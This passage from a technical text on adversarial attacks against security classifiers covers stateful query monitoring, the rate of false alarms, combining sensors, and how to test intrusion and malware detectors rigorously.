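A black-box attacker who estimates slopes or searches for a decision boundary has to send many similar inputs. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed keeping a history of queries so that the defender can catch an attack while the attacker is still preparing it. In the usual design, described in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), software reduces each query to a compact representation, compares it with the stored ones, and rejects the query or bans the account if two are too similar. One such defence, *Blacklight* (2020), reduced the success rate of existing attacks on image classifiers, in some cases to zero.

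An attacker who knows about the monitor can space the queries further apart. For example, the monitor might flag any two queries that differ by less than 0.02. In the toy detector with three features, an attacker who raises feature a by 0.01 to measure its weight gets caught. Raising it by 0.03 avoids the monitor and still gives a weight of 2.0, because the model is linear. With a neural network, larger steps give rougher estimates, so the monitor at least makes the attack harder. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) reports that adaptive attacks adjust the direction and size of their steps in this way. Chen and colleagues also designed an attack called query blinding against their own defence. Attackers can also spread the queries over many accounts.

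Harmless inputs can also resemble one another. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of still images from a security camera. Network traffic is at least as repetitive. A laptop that checks for mail every minute makes 1,440 nearly identical connections a day. The same paper describes an alternative that counts how many of an account's queries fall close to the decision boundary. It could catch an attacker who repeatedly halves the distance between an input that triggers an alert and one judged benign, since most of those queries land near the boundary.

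The best evidence for security software comes from malware detection. *MalProtect* (2023) reports that a query attack evaded unmonitored models more than 70% of the time on average. With earlier monitors based on similarity, the attack still succeeded more than 60% of the time in most cases. With MalProtect, which analyses queries in several ways, it succeeded at most about 18% of the time. None of these monitors can detect an attacker who experiments on a private copy of the product, as the researchers who fooled Cylance did.

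### The false-alarm problem

Like the classifier in the first section, a tamper detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, 10 million benign flows a day produce 10,000 false alarms. If attackers alter 20 flows and the detector catches 19, about one alarm in 527 is real. At five minutes per alarm, checking the false alarms would take about 833 hours, or an eight-hour day for 104 analysts.

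Running the tamper detector only on flows that the main classifier passes barely reduces the detector's false alarms. If the classifier flags 10,000 of the benign flows, the other 9.99 million still go to the tamper detector, which adds 9,990 false alarms.

| Detector | Unaltered inputs wrongly flagged | False alarms per 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| RLD | 2 of 39,058 | about 500 |
| FPC | 1 of 1,342 | about 7,500 |
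| Invented detector | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| AMDS, as set by its designers | 10% | 1,000,000 |

The figures for RLD and FPC are rough. One false alarm in 1,342 windows is consistent with a true rate of about 0.002% to 0.4%, or 200 to 40,000 per 10 million. Some of the unaltered windows also contained attacks, so the test doesn't measure how often ordinary traffic alone would raise an alarm.

Grouping each machine's alarms together can reduce analysts' workload. Suppose 10,000 machines each make 1,000 flows and average one false alarm a day. If analysts investigate only machines with at least five alarms that day, and false alarms are independent, about 37 machines will qualify by chance. False alarms may not be independent, however, because a new application could set off many on the same machine at once. An attacker who needs only three altered flows would escape notice.

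### Limiting the harm of one wrong verdict

No detector catches everything, so the rest of the system should tolerate mistakes. Two sensors that examine different evidence, such as network flows and host records, can help. Suppose sensor A misses 30% of altered attacks and sensor B misses 20%, each wrongly flags 0.1% of 10 million benign flows, and their errors are independent. If an alert requires only one sensor to flag the activity, the system misses 6% of altered attacks and raises about 20,000 false alarms. Requiring both sensors to flag it cuts the false alarms to about 10 but raises the miss rate to 44%.

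| When the system raises an alert | Altered attacks missed | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor A flags the flow | 30% | 10,000 |
| Sensor B flags the flow | 20% | 10,000 |
| Either sensor flags it | 6% | about 20,000 |
| Both sensors flag it | 44% | 10 |

Bunzel and Siwakoti suggest a version of the "either" rule, in which traffic counts as benign only if neither the intrusion detector nor the tamper detector flags it.

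*A First-Principles Evaluation of Graph-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* provides some of the evidence that using different sensors helps. Its white-box attack added a few harmless-looking connections around each attack. Without these additions, the detectors caught attack connections in eight combinations of detector and dataset. In six of the eight, 20 or fewer added connections hid all the attack connections the detector had caught, and in three of those six, two were enough. The additions left the detectors' other inputs unchanged, so a sensor that examined each connection separately would have had the same evidence as before. Such a sensor could still have its own weaknesses, and it would need its own data, maintenance and analysts' time.

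Fixed rules provide another independent check, since lowering a model's score doesn't affect a rule that blocks a known malicious address. In the 2022 phishing incident, other components caught the pages with altered logos. This supports using several kinds of check, though a single incident can't show how often they help. Rules need regular updates and, like signatures, miss new attacks. They can also limit what a model can do, for example by preventing it from isolating the payroll server.

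A person can make the final decision on disruptive actions like that. Human review makes it harder for an attacker to trigger a response that cuts off legitimate users, but it takes time. In the earlier example of an intruder who takes over one more host a minute, a ten-minute delay raises the defender's total loss from 1 to 121. It makes sense to let the system take minor, reversible steps at once, such as recording more detail or slowing a connection, and to reserve review for actions that would interrupt important work. Analysts who have to approve hundreds of requests a day may stop examining them carefully.

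The system also needs a safe default for when a component crashes, times out or returns no answer. Blocking everything whenever the detector fails would give attackers a reason to crash it, but allowing everything would let them in. An email attachment can usually be held for another check, but a hospital's network connection can't wait, so it may be safer to keep its traffic flowing under fixed rules and alert an operator. Choosing a default depends more on engineering judgement than on experiments, and the backup has to be ready and tested before anything fails.

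### Testing a defence

A useful test starts with a stated threat model, which sets out what the attacker knows and can change or observe. In *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026), the attacker can change only certain features, by at most ε, and can't see the data that the defender used to set the threshold. The attacker also treats each flow separately and doesn't adapt from one to the next, so the test doesn't cover attackers who learn from failed attempts. The paper notes that the altered feature values may not correspond to any traffic that someone could send.

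The altered traffic must also be valid. In *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025) checked altered flows against basic rules. For example, a flow can't use both TCP and UDP, and its service must suit its protocol. As many as 80.3% of the flows broke a rule, and removing them cut the measured severity of most attacks by 52% to 99.8%. But discarding invalid flows can understate the danger, because an attacker could aim for valid ones from the start. *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (2020) describes two attacks that did so, and their altered flows fooled other models up to 93% and 100% of the time. Following these rules doesn't prove that an attack works, so the most convincing test is to send the packets and check that they have the intended effect.

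Testers also need to attack the defence itself. Artifact, the second tamper detector in the NetDiffuser experiments, shows how misleading a test can be when it skips this step. Artifact looks for inputs that make a neural network uncertain, or whose representations inside the network lie far from those of known data. Kumar and colleagues adapted it from images to network traffic and tested it, along with MANDA, against FGSM and NetDiffuser. As before, a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

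| Dataset | Artifact, FGSM | Artifact, NetDiffuser | MANDA, FGSM | MANDA, NetDiffuser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 | 0.999 | 0.502 | 0.918 | 0.758 |
| CICIDS2017 | 0.990 | 0.525 | 0.890 | 0.858 |
| CICDDoS2019 | 0.941 | 0.632 | 0.993 | 0.922 |

Tested only against FGSM, Artifact would have seemed almost perfect on the first two datasets. Against NetDiffuser, it did little better than chance. NetDiffuser makes altered flows harder for tamper detectors generally to spot, but Kumar and colleagues did not tailor it to Artifact's particular signals. An attack that targeted those signals might remove the little protection left on CICDDoS2019. However, NetDiffuser's flows usually fooled the main classifier less often than FGSM's did, and missing an altered flow does little harm if the classifier still catches it.

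An adaptive attack is informative only if it is well built. Olukola and Rahimi ran two against AMDS and report a success rate of 4.2% for the stronger one. Both attacks were meant partly to lower the system's suspicion score, but neither did. On the stronger attack's inputs, the six models were 95.8% accurate without AMDS and 94.4% accurate with it, so the low success rate is not evidence that AMDS helped. Testers can check an attack by removing the limit on the size of its changes. The attack could then replace all the features of a hostile flow with those of a harmless one, so its success rate should approach 100%. If it doesn't, the attack is probably faulty.

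Error rates on clean and altered traffic should appear separately, at the same threshold. Alatawi combines them in a Robustness Index:

(balanced accuracy + F1 − attack success rate + 1) ÷ 3

A detector with balanced accuracy and F1 of 0.90 and an attack success rate of 10% scores 0.90 on the index. A detector with perfect accuracy and F1 on its test set gets the same score if a separate attack succeeds against it 30% of the time. An owner choosing between them would need the separate figures, which Alatawi publishes along with a warning against using the index alone.

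A detector's threshold should be set using data that predates the test data. PIKACHU, a detector in the graph-based evaluation, set its threshold using the labelled test data. On records from the Los Alamos National Laboratory, it caught at least one event in 59.6% of attack campaigns. With the threshold fixed on an earlier period, it caught no events in any campaign. Choosing the threshold from a random sample of earlier data can also be unreliable. The share of attack events that another detector caught varied by up to 70 percentage points across ten random samples.

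A detector's false alarm rate can drift even if its threshold was chosen carefully. Zaro set three detectors to flag 1% of harmless flows, then tested them on traffic from later in each recording, where they flagged 1.4% to 1.6%. On a network with 10 million harmless flows a day, that would mean 40,000 to 60,000 extra false alarms daily. The recordings covered only five days, so the rate could drift much further over a year of use.
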